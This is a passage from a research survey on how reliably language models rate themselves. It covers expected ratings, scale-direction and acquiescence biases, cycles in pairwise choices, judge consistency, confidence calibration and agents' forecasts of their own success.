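*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports high volatility over repeated tests. Studies of repeatability differ in models, settings and questionnaires, so there is no general figure, and repeatability should be measured in each new study. A steady total doesn't mean that answers to single questions are steady, because random changes partly cancel when the answers are added up.

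### Reading the rating from the probabilities

Researchers can avoid sampling noise by looking at the probabilities from which the program draws the answer. If the model must answer with a single digit, they take the probability of each digit, rescale these so that they add up to 1, and compute

expected rating = sum over all digits of (digit × its probability).

Suppose a model rates its happiness in two conversations, with these probabilities:

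| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Second conversation | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

The most probable digit is 5 in both conversations, so a program that always picks it would show no difference. Sampling one digit from each would produce a tie 36% of the time. The expected ratings differ by one point, and each stays the same on every run. The average of many sampled answers would approach these values, but an average of ten would typically be off by about 0.2.

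Martorell and Bianchi used expected ratings. In one case, LLaMA 3.1 8B answered 5 and its expected rating was 5.29. Across all their happiness ratings, the expected rating correlated at 0.44 with the probe reading taken as the answer began, compared with 0.35 for the most probable digit and 0.31 for a sampled one. For impulsivity, all three correlations were 0.10 or lower, so a finer reading doesn't help much when the rating contains little information.

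Girrbach and colleagues tested models on texts written by other systems. Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 70B identified the better of two responses more often with expected ratings than with ordinary grades (80% against 74% for Phi-4, 80% against 76% for Llama), but Qwen3 14B did so less often (64% against 74%). Expected ratings did not help Phi-4 or Llama match reference grades for single responses. They seem to help mainly by producing fewer ties.

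The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider offers. It is also simplest on a scale from 0 to 9, where every rating is one digit.

### Which way the scale runs

If a model favours high numbers or the first option in a list, reversing the scale will change its score. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer options moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) reversed a depression questionnaire, which lowered the scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama enough to change their severity category, while Qwen's rose slightly. Both studies had models answer as invented people. Stated confidence may be less sensitive. When Dai and Wang swapped the labels at the ends of the scale, GPT-5.2's meta-d′ ratio fell only a little.

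*Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) corrects for a model's bias towards high or low numbers by running a moral questionnaire with the scale in both directions and averaging the results. Suppose a model's unbiased answer on a scale from 1 to 6 would be 4, but its bias adds half a point. It scores 4.5 on the normal scale. On the reversed scale, its unbiased answer would be 3, so it scores 3.5, which converts back to 7 − 3.5 = 3.5. The average of 4.5 and 3.5 is the unbiased answer, 4.

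This works only if the lean is equally strong in both directions. It also misses a model that agrees with every statement, because such a model will choose "agree" whichever number stands for it.

### Agreeing with whatever the statement asserts

Survey researchers use reverse-worded items to detect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. For example, an anxiety questionnaire might include both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while an acquiescent person agrees with both.

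Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use such pairs to separate a trait from a lean towards one end of the scale:

trait = midpoint + (average on normal items − average on reversed items) / 2

lean = (average on normal items + average on reversed items) / 2 − midpoint.

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the normal anxiety items and 3.6 on the reversed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its trait score is 3.3, slightly above the midpoint of 3, and its lean is 0.9. The model would have scored 4.2 and looked very anxious on a questionnaire with only normal items, but would have scored 2.4 and looked calm on one with only reversed items.

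Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality test to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. People who gave high numbers to a trait's normal items tended to give low numbers to its reversed items, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. Models that gave high numbers to the normal items tended to give high numbers to the reversed ones too, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.81. They estimate that this tendency to choose high or low numbers whichever way an item is worded accounts for 81 to 90% of the differences between models, but only 9 to 16% of those between people. Commercial models showed the tendency less than open models but more than the average person.

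A ranking of models on a one-sided questionnaire may therefore mostly reflect their leans. The order of a single model's answers is less affected, because a constant lean raises them all equally and so doesn't change the order of statements worded in the same direction. The percentages are also compatible with models having traits. The models' trait scores lie close together, so even a moderate lean can account for most of the differences between models.

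The lean also makes bad questionnaires look reliable. A common check is Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the answers to a set of items rise and fall together. On scales with few or no reversed items, the models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as evidence of a real trait. On balanced scales, it fell to around zero or below. Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in fresh and running conversations, with written answers and with probabilities, and when they reversed the answer options. Using expected values therefore removes sampling noise but not this bias.

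Some models lean towards the low end, so "acquiescence" doesn't quite describe what they do. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models about legal texts in English and found a bias towards the word "no". "Do you agree that...?" produced more "no" answers than a neutral choice between two options. So did "Do you disagree that...?" in four of the five models, although "no" then means agreement. These questions weren't about the models themselves, but a yes-or-no self-assessment could easily have the same problem.

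### Wording and earlier conversation

Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, gave seven models a 120-item personality test, asking each question either in a fresh conversation or with all earlier questions and answers in view. They repeated the test with small changes, such as replacing "Strongly agree" with "Completely Aligned". In fresh conversations, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the same score in all three runs on 87% of the items when nothing changed, but on only 12% when the wording of the options changed. Changing the order of the options had the same effect.

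When earlier answers were visible, agreement between answers to differently worded questions rose to 70%. This consistency doesn't show that the answers are right, because the model can treat its earlier answers as examples to follow. Keeping the earlier conversation visible also shifted the personality scores, most of all for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. Question order also affected the results for Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B. These are all old models, and newer ones may be steadier.

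A conversation about something else can also change a rating. The simulated patients' scores rose in four of five models over nine neutral exchanges. In Martorell and Bianchi's ten-turn conversations, average self-ratings of happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity all rose, by 0.30 to 0.86 points out of 9. They left earlier rating questions out of the conversation, which was sensible because asking for a rating can change the state being rated (see a later section).

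### Whether "it depends" is allowed

A questionnaire can force a model to choose an answer or let it decline. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how this affects the gap between the values models endorse and the choices they make. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, matters more, and used the answers to rank 16 values. They then ranked the values again from the models' choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas and correlated the two rankings.

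When the models had to pick a side throughout, Llama-3.1-405B's correlation was about 0.2. When they could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, it rose to about 0.7, and most other models improved too. The researchers left the neutral answers out of the ranking, so it rested on the pairs where a model had a clear preference. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, many correlations fell to zero or below, because the models rarely took a side and the few remaining choices couldn't support a ranking. (Whether pairwise choices fit a single ranking at all is the subject of the next section.)

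The form of the question also changed how capability appeared to affect the match between values and choices. Among the 16 models with a capability score, more capable models showed no closer match when every answer was forced (a correlation of −0.20), but a clearly closer one when neutral answers were allowed in the abstract questions only (0.58).

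## Do a model's ratings form one consistent order?

Numerical ratings always form an order because numbers can be sorted. Pairwise comparisons are a harder test of consistency. If a model has to choose which question it is surer about in every pair from a set, its choices may not fit any ranking. In that case, a rank correlation between "the model's order" and the facts has no clear meaning.

Suppose a model has answered a chemistry question, a law question and a history question, and a researcher asks how sure it is of each. Its replies can fail to form an order in four ways:

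| Test | Replies that fail it |
|---|---|
| No cycles | Surer about chemistry than law, about law than history, and about history than chemistry |
| Consistent ties | Equally sure about chemistry and law, and about law and history, but surer about chemistry than history |
| Same verdict after a swap | Surer about chemistry when the chemistry question comes first, but about law when the law question comes first |
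| Scores agree with choices | Rates chemistry at 80% and law at 90%, but picks chemistry as the one it is surer about |

Inconsistent ties can be harmless. If the model only detects differences above a certain size, it may tie chemistry with law and law with history but still place chemistry above history, because only the combined gap is large enough to detect. A cycle is more serious because no ranking of the three questions fits it.

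Three forced choices have eight possible outcomes and two of them are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, count cycles in larger sets with a classical formula:

cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum over all items of w(w − 1)/2,

where n is the number of items and w is the number of comparisons an item wins. If five items win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, there are 10 − 8 = 2 cycles. Five items can produce at most five cycles, so the "coefficient of consistency" is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. It is 1 when there are no cycles and close to 0 for random choices among many items.

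A ranking without cycles isn't necessarily repeatable, because a model could make up a new order for every run and never produce a cycle. Pokharel and colleagues had three small models prioritise homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama produced the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen's rankings were the most repeatable on all four, yet it produced the most cycles on three of them.

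### Noise around one ranking, or several rankings

A few cycles don't prove that a model's ratings have no consistent order. Suppose a model is most confident about chemistry, then law, then history, but its choices are noisy. It picks chemistry over law 60% of the time, law over history 70% of the time, and chemistry over history 78% of the time. If a researcher asks about each pair once, the replies will form a cycle about 19% of the time.

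Asking many times separates this kind of noise from other explanations. If each item has one hidden score and every comparison adds the same kind of independent noise, only the gap between two scores matters. The gap between chemistry and history is the sum of the other two gaps, so that comparison should be the easiest. This gives a rule called strong stochastic transitivity, where p(A, B) is how often the model picks A over B:

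if p(A, B) ≥ ½ and p(B, C) ≥ ½, then p(A, C) ≥ the larger of the two.

In the example, the model must pick chemistry over history at least 70% of the time. If it picked chemistry only 55% of the time, chemistry would still be ahead in every comparison, but noise around a single ranking couldn't explain the result.

A model that switches between several rankings can produce a cycle in its overall choices, even if each ranking is consistent. Suppose it uses the order chemistry, law, history a third of the time; law, history, chemistry another third; and history, chemistry, law the rest. It then picks chemistry over law two-thirds of the time, law over history two-thirds of the time, and history over chemistry two-thirds of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in elections in the 18th century.

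Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested which explanation fits. Seven open models compared every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two US cities and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions. The researchers measured the average violation of strong stochastic transitivity and compared it with 1,000 simulated datasets in which all choices came from a single noisy ranking.

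In nearly all combinations of model and task, the models' violations were larger than this noise could explain. This held when the researchers analysed each wording and presentation order separately, so neither wording nor order can be the whole cause. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete.

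Chawla and colleagues also fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, in which the model draws one ranking for each choice and follows it with some noise. The mixture predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. It helped most with moral dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all with jokes and city sizes. The extra rankings sometimes look more like confusion about an item than competing points of view. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

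The evidence against a single noisy ranking is stronger than the evidence for several rankings. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture put practically all its weight on one ranking, even though the earlier test had found too many violations for a single noisy ranking. Something other than a mixture of rankings must be producing the violations in those cases. For instance, the model might weigh different features in different pairs. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could also look like a mixture.

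*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) found even less support for mixtures. Five models judged which of two moral violations was worse, in 12 sets of comparisons each. The researchers read the chance of each choice directly from the models' probabilities, so there was no sampling noise. A single ranking fitted 60% of the 60 sets when the model only had to favour the higher-ranked violation at least half the time, but 13% when it had to do so at least 90% of the time. A mixture of rankings fitted 22%. Mixtures can fail because any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), so the chances of those choices can't add up to more than 200%.

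Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture predicts choices better than one ranking does, while Wasson and colleagues required a mixture to fit choices exactly. A mixture can meet the first standard without meeting the second, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

Their study also shows how averaging can create an apparent order. Swapping the two violations changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. But when the researchers averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, and these rankings were very similar. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Averaging self-ratings over several wordings could mislead in the same way, so it is worth checking the order within each wording first.

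### Choices with no right answer

Another way to measure inconsistency is to count how many choices would have to change for a single ranking to fit them all. In a three-item cycle, reversing any one of the three choices is enough. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, used this count for choices that hardly matter, between two numbers, two first names or two invented city names. They asked for the model's preference on each pair in 50 different wordings and took the majority answer. To remove all cycles from the majority answers, they had to reverse 17% of the number comparisons, 9% of the city comparisons and 7% of the name comparisons.

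The results for single wordings varied far more. Fitting the answers to "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" into one order required reversing a third of the comparisons, whereas a question about which number the model "would put first" required reversing only 0.2%. The model seems to have taken the second question as a request to sort the numbers, so its near-perfect consistency probably has nothing to do with preference. The counts for single wordings also include position effects, because if a model changes its choice when the options swap places, one of its two answers has to be reversed whatever the ranking.

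Choices may become more consistent when they have consequences, or when models improve. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. More capable models produced fewer cycles. Since every model had to act on its choices, the study can't show whether this made the choices more consistent.

### Evidence from models that judge texts

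Most research on position effects and on conflicts between scores and choices concerns models that judge other systems' texts. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models' grades from 1 to 5 with their direct choices between the same texts. The two conflicted in 23% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B, 28% for GPT-4o and 37% for the small Llama-3.2-3B. These figures include pairs where the model graded both texts equally but then chose one, a much milder conflict than choosing the text with the lower grade. A 100-point scale combined with expected ratings (the probability-weighted averages from the previous section) reduced the conflicts to 15% for Llama-3.1-70B and 23% for GPT-4o.

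Much of the conflict may therefore come from scores that are too coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores on a 0–100 scale and gave both texts the same score in 67% of pairs. The study then had GPT-5 compare the texts directly. On tied pairs where a reference score favored one text, it nearly always made a choice and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could detect differences that its scores didn't show.

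But a forced choice can suggest a difference where there is hardly any. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority. Yagubyan randomized the order of the two answers, so position effects probably caused some of these reversals. When the models scored the answers separately, the average gap was only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini.

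Swapping the order of two texts changes a model's verdict mostly when the texts are close in quality. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found reversals in about 24% to 45% of pairs of search results, with more reversals in harder pairs. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), six models compared school texts by readability and student essays by quality. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap in 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter.

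These reversals often do little damage to the overall ranking. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict in only 22% of all pairs of school texts, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet its ranking agreed with the human one almost as well (a correlation of 0.68 compared with 0.69). Across all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the accuracy of the ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs and 0.56 with overall consistency. The weaker correlation could be due to chance, given so few data points.

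The number of cycles depends on how researchers treat these reversals. Brocai and Becker counted a reversed verdict as a tie and found no pure cycles, only violations that involved ties. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tested models on long answers to questions, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

A model that favours the first option, reuses a few round numbers or wavers between near-equals when it judges texts will probably do the same when it rates itself. The accuracy figures don't carry over to self-ratings, because a judge can read both texts, but a model asked whether it apologises more often than it refuses has no record of its behaviour to read (a later section covers such paired questions). The finding that reversals do little damage may not carry over either, because it depends on having enough distant pairs, and nearly all pairs are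 close if a model is about equally sure of most of its answers.

### Turning choices into confidence scores

Confidence is a favourable case for pairwise self-rating, because the model can see the answers it is comparing. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, call their method relative confidence estimation. It has four steps:

1. The model answers every question in a set.
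2. The researcher pairs each question with several others at random, up to 15 in the largest tests.
3. The model sees both questions with its own answers and says which one it is more confident it answered correctly.
4. An algorithm converts all the choices into one score per question.

One such algorithm is Elo, the rating system used in chess. Each question is a player, and each choice is a match that one question wins. All questions start with a score of 1,000. Before each match, the algorithm calculates the winner's expected chance of winning:

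expected chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((loser's score − winner's score) / 400)).

The winner then gains 32 × (1 − expected chance) points and the loser loses the same number, so a surprising result moves the scores further. (The constants 400 and 32 are common in chess. Shrivastava and colleagues use a single adjustable constant for both.)

Suppose the model is more confident about chemistry than law. Both had an expected chance of 0.5, so chemistry rises to 1,016 and law falls to 984. If the model is then more confident about law than history, law rises to about 1,001 and history falls to 983. If it completes the cycle by choosing history over chemistry, the final scores are about 998 for chemistry and 1,001 for the other two. The contradictory choices almost cancel out, and the small remaining differences depend on the order of the matches. Shrivastava and colleagues go through the list of choices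 several times so that the scores stabilize.

The Bradley–Terry model uses all the choices at once, so their order doesn't matter. It gives each question a score s and assumes that

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

A computer searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. In the earlier example of noisy choices, history gets 0, law 0.85 and chemistry 1.25. Only the gaps matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. The gap of 0.40 between chemistry and law gives the 60% chance of choosing chemistry, and the gap of 1.25 between chemistry and history gives the 78% chance. Multiplying the scores by about 174 converts them to the Elo scale. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues add a constant for the advantage of the first position, so that a model's position bias doesn't distort its task scores.

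Bradley–Terry scores always form an order, even when the choices don't. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that if A's score is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must also be higher than C's, so the scores can't represent a cycle. A model that always chose chemistry over law, law over history and history over chemistry would get three equal scores and look undecided, even though its choice on each pair never changed. Researchers should therefore test for cycles before they fit the scores.

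Shrivastava and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives on 14 multiple-choice datasets. In one, the model gave a single confidence rating from 0 to 1. In the other, they sampled 15 answers and ratings for each question and combined them. They scored each method with a version of AURC that averages accuracy instead of error rates, so higher is better. The gains are in percentage points:

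| Model | Gain over a single rating | Gain over 15 combined ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |

The average gain was 3.5 points over a single rating and 1.7 over combined ratings. The table reports results from whichever of three algorithms worked best for each model, so the smallest gains deserve some caution. (The third algorithm, TrueSkill, extends Elo by tracking how uncertain each score is.) However, the choice of algorithm made little difference, and the type of question mattered more. For Llama, relative confidence did better than both alternatives on most science subjects, but combined ratings did better on everyday reasoning.

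GPT-4o was better at saying which of two questions was harder for it when it could see its answers (87.2%) than when it could not (81.9%). The lower result was also below the 84.0% for a single rating. Asking the model to reason before choosing did not improve on the 87.2% (it scored 86.8%).

Part of the gain probably comes from breaking ties. In earlier work by Shrivastava and colleagues, GPT-4 gave half of its answers a confidence of exactly 0.9. Expected ratings also break ties and need far fewer calls to the model, but the study didn't compare them with relative confidence. All five models date from 2023 and 2024, so the gains may differ for current models. A later section covers training models on such comparisons.

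The resulting scores can order a model's answers but don't measure how likely each answer is to be correct. Shrivastava and colleagues rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, so some answer gets a 1 even if every answer is wrong. Turning the scores into calibrated probabilities requires a record of which answers were correct. The scores also can't be used to rank models against each other, because each model's questions were compared only with one another.

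## How well do models rate the correctness and quality of their own answers?

Early research took ratings from the probabilities that models assign to their replies. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models propose an answer, asked them whether it was true, and used the probability of the reply "True" as the rating. The calibration of these ratings was encouraging and improved with model size. Later chatbots were also trained on human feedback, which seemed to make such probabilities less well calibrated. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude were usually better calibrated when they wrote out their confidence, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE).

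A recent comparison in automated grading supports that result for calibration but not for ordering. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven open models decide whether students' science answers met a given item on a marking scheme. They tested three estimates of the probability that each yes-or-no verdict was right: the model's own rating from 1 to 10 (rescaled to 0 to 1), the agreement among five sampled verdicts, and the probability the model gave to the word "yes" or "no". The table shows averages over three collections of student answers.

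| Estimate of confidence | ECE, all models | AUROC, small models | AUROC, large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | 0.166 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.229 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Probability of the verdict | 0.235 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Self-ratings were the best calibrated, but all three estimates were poor at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. In large models, the verdict's probability separated right from wrong verdicts slightly better than the self-rating did on two of the three collections.

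Agreement between samples is poorly calibrated because the samples are usually unanimous, which counts as 100% confidence. All five agreed 89.5% of the time, but the majority verdict was right only about 74% of the time. Self-ratings have an advantage in calibration that has little to do with self-knowledge. A rating of 8 rescales to 0.78, so a model that habitually answers 8 will look well calibrated if it is right about three-quarters of the time.

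Because the ratings order the verdicts only weakly, a school that accepted a 5% error rate among automatic verdicts could automate only about 11 to 20% of all verdicts, even in the best runs. More reasoning didn't reliably improve calibration. GPT-OSS-120B, the best-calibrated model, had almost the same ECE at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The reasoning version of Qwen3-80B was better calibrated than the ordinary version on long chemistry answers (0.142 against 0.197) but worse on both collections of short answers.

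### A radiology exam that scores confidence

RadLE 2.0 ("Radiology's Last Exam") tests newer models on a task where confident errors are dangerous. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. For each case, they either named a diagnosis and rated their confidence from 0 to 4, or said "I don't know". The lab has announced a full paper, and the results so far come from The Decoder's article *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

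A correct diagnosis with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

This score mixes accuracy, calibration and ordering. The maximum works out at 10 points per case, so a model that claimed full confidence every time and got 138 of the 200 cases right would score 760. A model that got 76 cases right with full confidence and declined the rest would also score 760, even though its confidence would perfectly separate the cases it could get right from those it couldn't, and the first model's would not separate them at all.

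Other results from the exam suggest that confidence did affect the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, with accuracy close to that of the radiologists, but Claude Fable 5 scored higher when confidence was counted. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first on an index of how well a model hands uncertain cases to a human. Open models and models trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. According to the lab, several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often.

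Accuracy on such cases has improved quickly. On the first version of the exam, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported 83% accuracy for radiologists, 45% for trainees and 30% for GPT-5, the best model at the time. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). The published scores for the first version measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether self-assessment improved as quickly.

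### Can agents predict whether they will succeed?

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A good forecast of the agent's success would help the user decide whether to start the task, stop it halfway or check the result.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave higher predictions to tasks they could solve than to tasks they couldn't more often than chance. Calibration and ordering both improved with general capability among the Claude models, but not among the Llama or GPT models.

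Small models are especially overconfident. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) had three models forecast their success at command-line tasks and then let them try each task 32 times. GLM-5.2, a leading open model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its rate by 38 and 41 points. All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder set, but not by enough.

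On one of these tasks, Qwen and GLM each predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen in none. On another task, Qwen predicted 18% and succeeded once, while GLM predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times. So Qwen's forecasts contain some information about its limits but can be badly wrong on individual tasks.

#### Learning from failure

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models become more realistic after failing. They offered each model nine contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 if the model solved a programming task and cost $1 if it failed. The model could solve half of the tasks they chose, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The model could see the results of its earlier attempts.

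Every model still predicted a success rate above 50% on the ninth contract, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline about half the contracts, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it hadn't become better at telling which tasks it could solve. Its predictions had always ranked the tasks somewhat usefully, and it now applied a stricter cut-off to that ranking. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract and earned almost nothing.

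#### During and after the work

Whether forecasts improve as an agent gets further into a task depends on the task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult software repairs. A separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work and again after reading the finished repair. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied five open models that searched the web for answers to hard questions and stated their confidence at every step.

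| Task | When rated | Model | Stated chance of success | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | Before | GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 35% | 0.62 |
| | | Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% | 0.53 |
| | | Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% | 0.64 |
| Software repair | After | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| | | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| | | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |
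| Web research | Halfway | Five open models | 77% | 31% | 0.60 |
| Web research | At the end | Five open models | 65% | 31% | 0.85 |

The research agents are heavily overconfident, so their 65% should not be read literally, but their final confidence still orders runs well enough for a user to pick a cut-off. Li and colleagues flagged every run that ended with confidence below 90%. Of the flagged runs, 88% were failures, and the flagged runs included 76% of all failures. Restarting flagged runs also produced more correct answers than interrupting agents whose confidence dropped midway, for a similar number of steps.

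The same agents' confidence was much less informative halfway through a run. Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs had at least one change, and the average was 8.5 per run. If an agent is 70% confident in a line of search that it later drops, that rating has little to do with the final answer. Confidence became more informative after the last change. Compared with its average over the first 70% of the run, confidence was 15 points higher at the end of successful runs and 6 points lower at the end of failed ones.

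For software repair, both calibration and ordering were poor. The margins of error on the AUROCs are about ±0.12 or more, so most of the figures are compatible with chance. All three models did slightly better when rating their chances before the work than after it, though these differences could also be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer. One model gave a task a 45% chance of success because an important setting was hard to determine. After it saw a neat repair, its estimate was 82%, but the repair failed.

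The ordering isn't always this weak on programming tasks. Li and colleagues also tested three models on command-line tasks, where the models' final confidence had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87. These agents had run commands and seen the output, whereas the reviewers of the software repairs could read files but not run code. That may explain much of the difference, although the models and tasks also differed.

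Growing doubt during the work isn't necessarily a sign of failure either. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the software repairs to 17% at three-quarters, well below its actual success rate. The estimates fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, and AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. In Barkan and colleagues' test on another set of software repairs, Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked. Only four of the ten models in that test ordered their successes and failures significantly better after finishing than at the first step.

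Weak models can fail even more completely. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on simulated household chores, text adventures and online shopping. Before any special training, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.52, 0.58 and 0.46. A predictor that knew only the step number and the length of the model's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. Part of the problem was that the model often didn't give a usable rating, and Hathidara counted these cases as 50%. In one test on the shopping task, only 8% of its ratings were in the right format. (A later section covers what training did for this agent.)

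#### Better calibration without better ordering

Kaddour and colleagues tried to reduce overconfidence by telling the reviewing model to look for bugs before giving its estimate. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30. But its estimates fell by almost the same amount for working repairs (11 points) as for failed ones (12 points), and AUROC, which measures how well the estimates separate the two, fell from 0.58 to 0.55.

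Platt scaling of the original estimates improved calibration far more, bringing the ECE to 0.01. But the ordering of the estimates was still close to chance, so nearly all the recalibrated estimates must be close to the overall success rate of 35%.

Searching for bugs may have helped Claude Opus 4.5 distinguish failed repairs from working ones. Its estimates fell by 16 points for failed repairs and 8 for working ones, and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. With 100 tasks, this improvement could still be due to chance.

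### Why effort can be a better question than confidence

Asking models about something other than their confidence may work better. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had 12 models rate their confidence and six other things from 1 to 10 after each answer. Three of the six concerned competence: the effort the task took, the model's ability to do it and its understanding of it. The other three were closer to feelings: how pleasant the task was, how it affected the model's self-esteem and how relevant it was to the model's goals. The 38 tasks included chess puzzles, proverb translation, programming and expert-level exam questions.

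Ratings of effort and ability usually separated correct from incorrect answers better than confidence did. Using the best of the seven ratings for each model raised AUROC by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the group of models and the difficulty of the tasks. This gain is somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked the best rating after seeing the results. But when they combined each rating with confidence, effort also added the most information, while the ratings of feelings added almost nothing.

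Effort ratings also had the lowest calibration error and the highest resolution on average. Confidence and ability ratings were nearly always too optimistic, while effort ratings were sometimes too pessimistic. On hard tasks, confidence ratings remained far too high even in large models. The ordering results are more reliable because they don't depend on converting the ratings into estimates of success.

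An invented example shows how effort can have the better order. Suppose a model answers four questions and gets the last two wrong:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Confidence | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Effort | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |

Confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 here because all the confidence ratings are tied. Effort, with its scale reversed, has an AUROC of 1. A model that has just given an answer has an obvious reason to rate it as probably right, but it can report high effort without casting doubt on the answer.

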